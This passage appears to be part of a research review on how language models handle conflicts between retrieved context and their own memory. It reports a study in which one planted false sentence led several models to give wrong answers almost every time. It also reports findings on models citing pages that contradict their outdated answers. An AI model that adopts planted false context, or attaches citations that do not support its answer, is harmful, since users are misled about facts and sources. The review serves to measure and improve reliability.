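Large models behave quite differently on short factual questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98% to 99% of the time, and almost as often for well-known facts. The instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told these models to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer only 6% to 12% of the time. A single blunt sentence is easier to follow than five long passages, and the models didn't have to cite anything, but the results still make it risky to extend the trend in the Qwen family to much larger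 models.

The closest test with citations uses facts that really changed. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as footballers' clubs and company executives. Each model got the same ten search results for a question and could open the pages. The table gives the share of answers with a citation to a page that contradicted them:

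| Model | Contradicted by a cited page |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 6.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 9.4% |

The smallest model did worst here, although the models come from different families and differ in more than size. When users asked for sources and the answer was out of date, 27 of 33 citations for the disputed fact led to a page that contradicted the answer. When the answer was current, only 6 of 694 did. A verifier that read the cited pages could catch most of these errors.

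Outdated answers can also come from search results rather than memory. In the sports questions, 70% of the sets of search results contained the old club in a snippet. Many errors also came from not reading the right page. Walters and colleagues asked gemma-4-31b to check 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. It accepted 14 when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. Putting the page in the prompt only halved qwen3-8b's errors, from 16 to 8 of 49.

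No published study seems to have run the substitution test on a leading model. Abbas and colleagues explain that their method needs probabilities that aren't available from closed models, but only the detectors need them. Anyone who can edit the passages and compare two answers could measure how often answers from memory carry citations.
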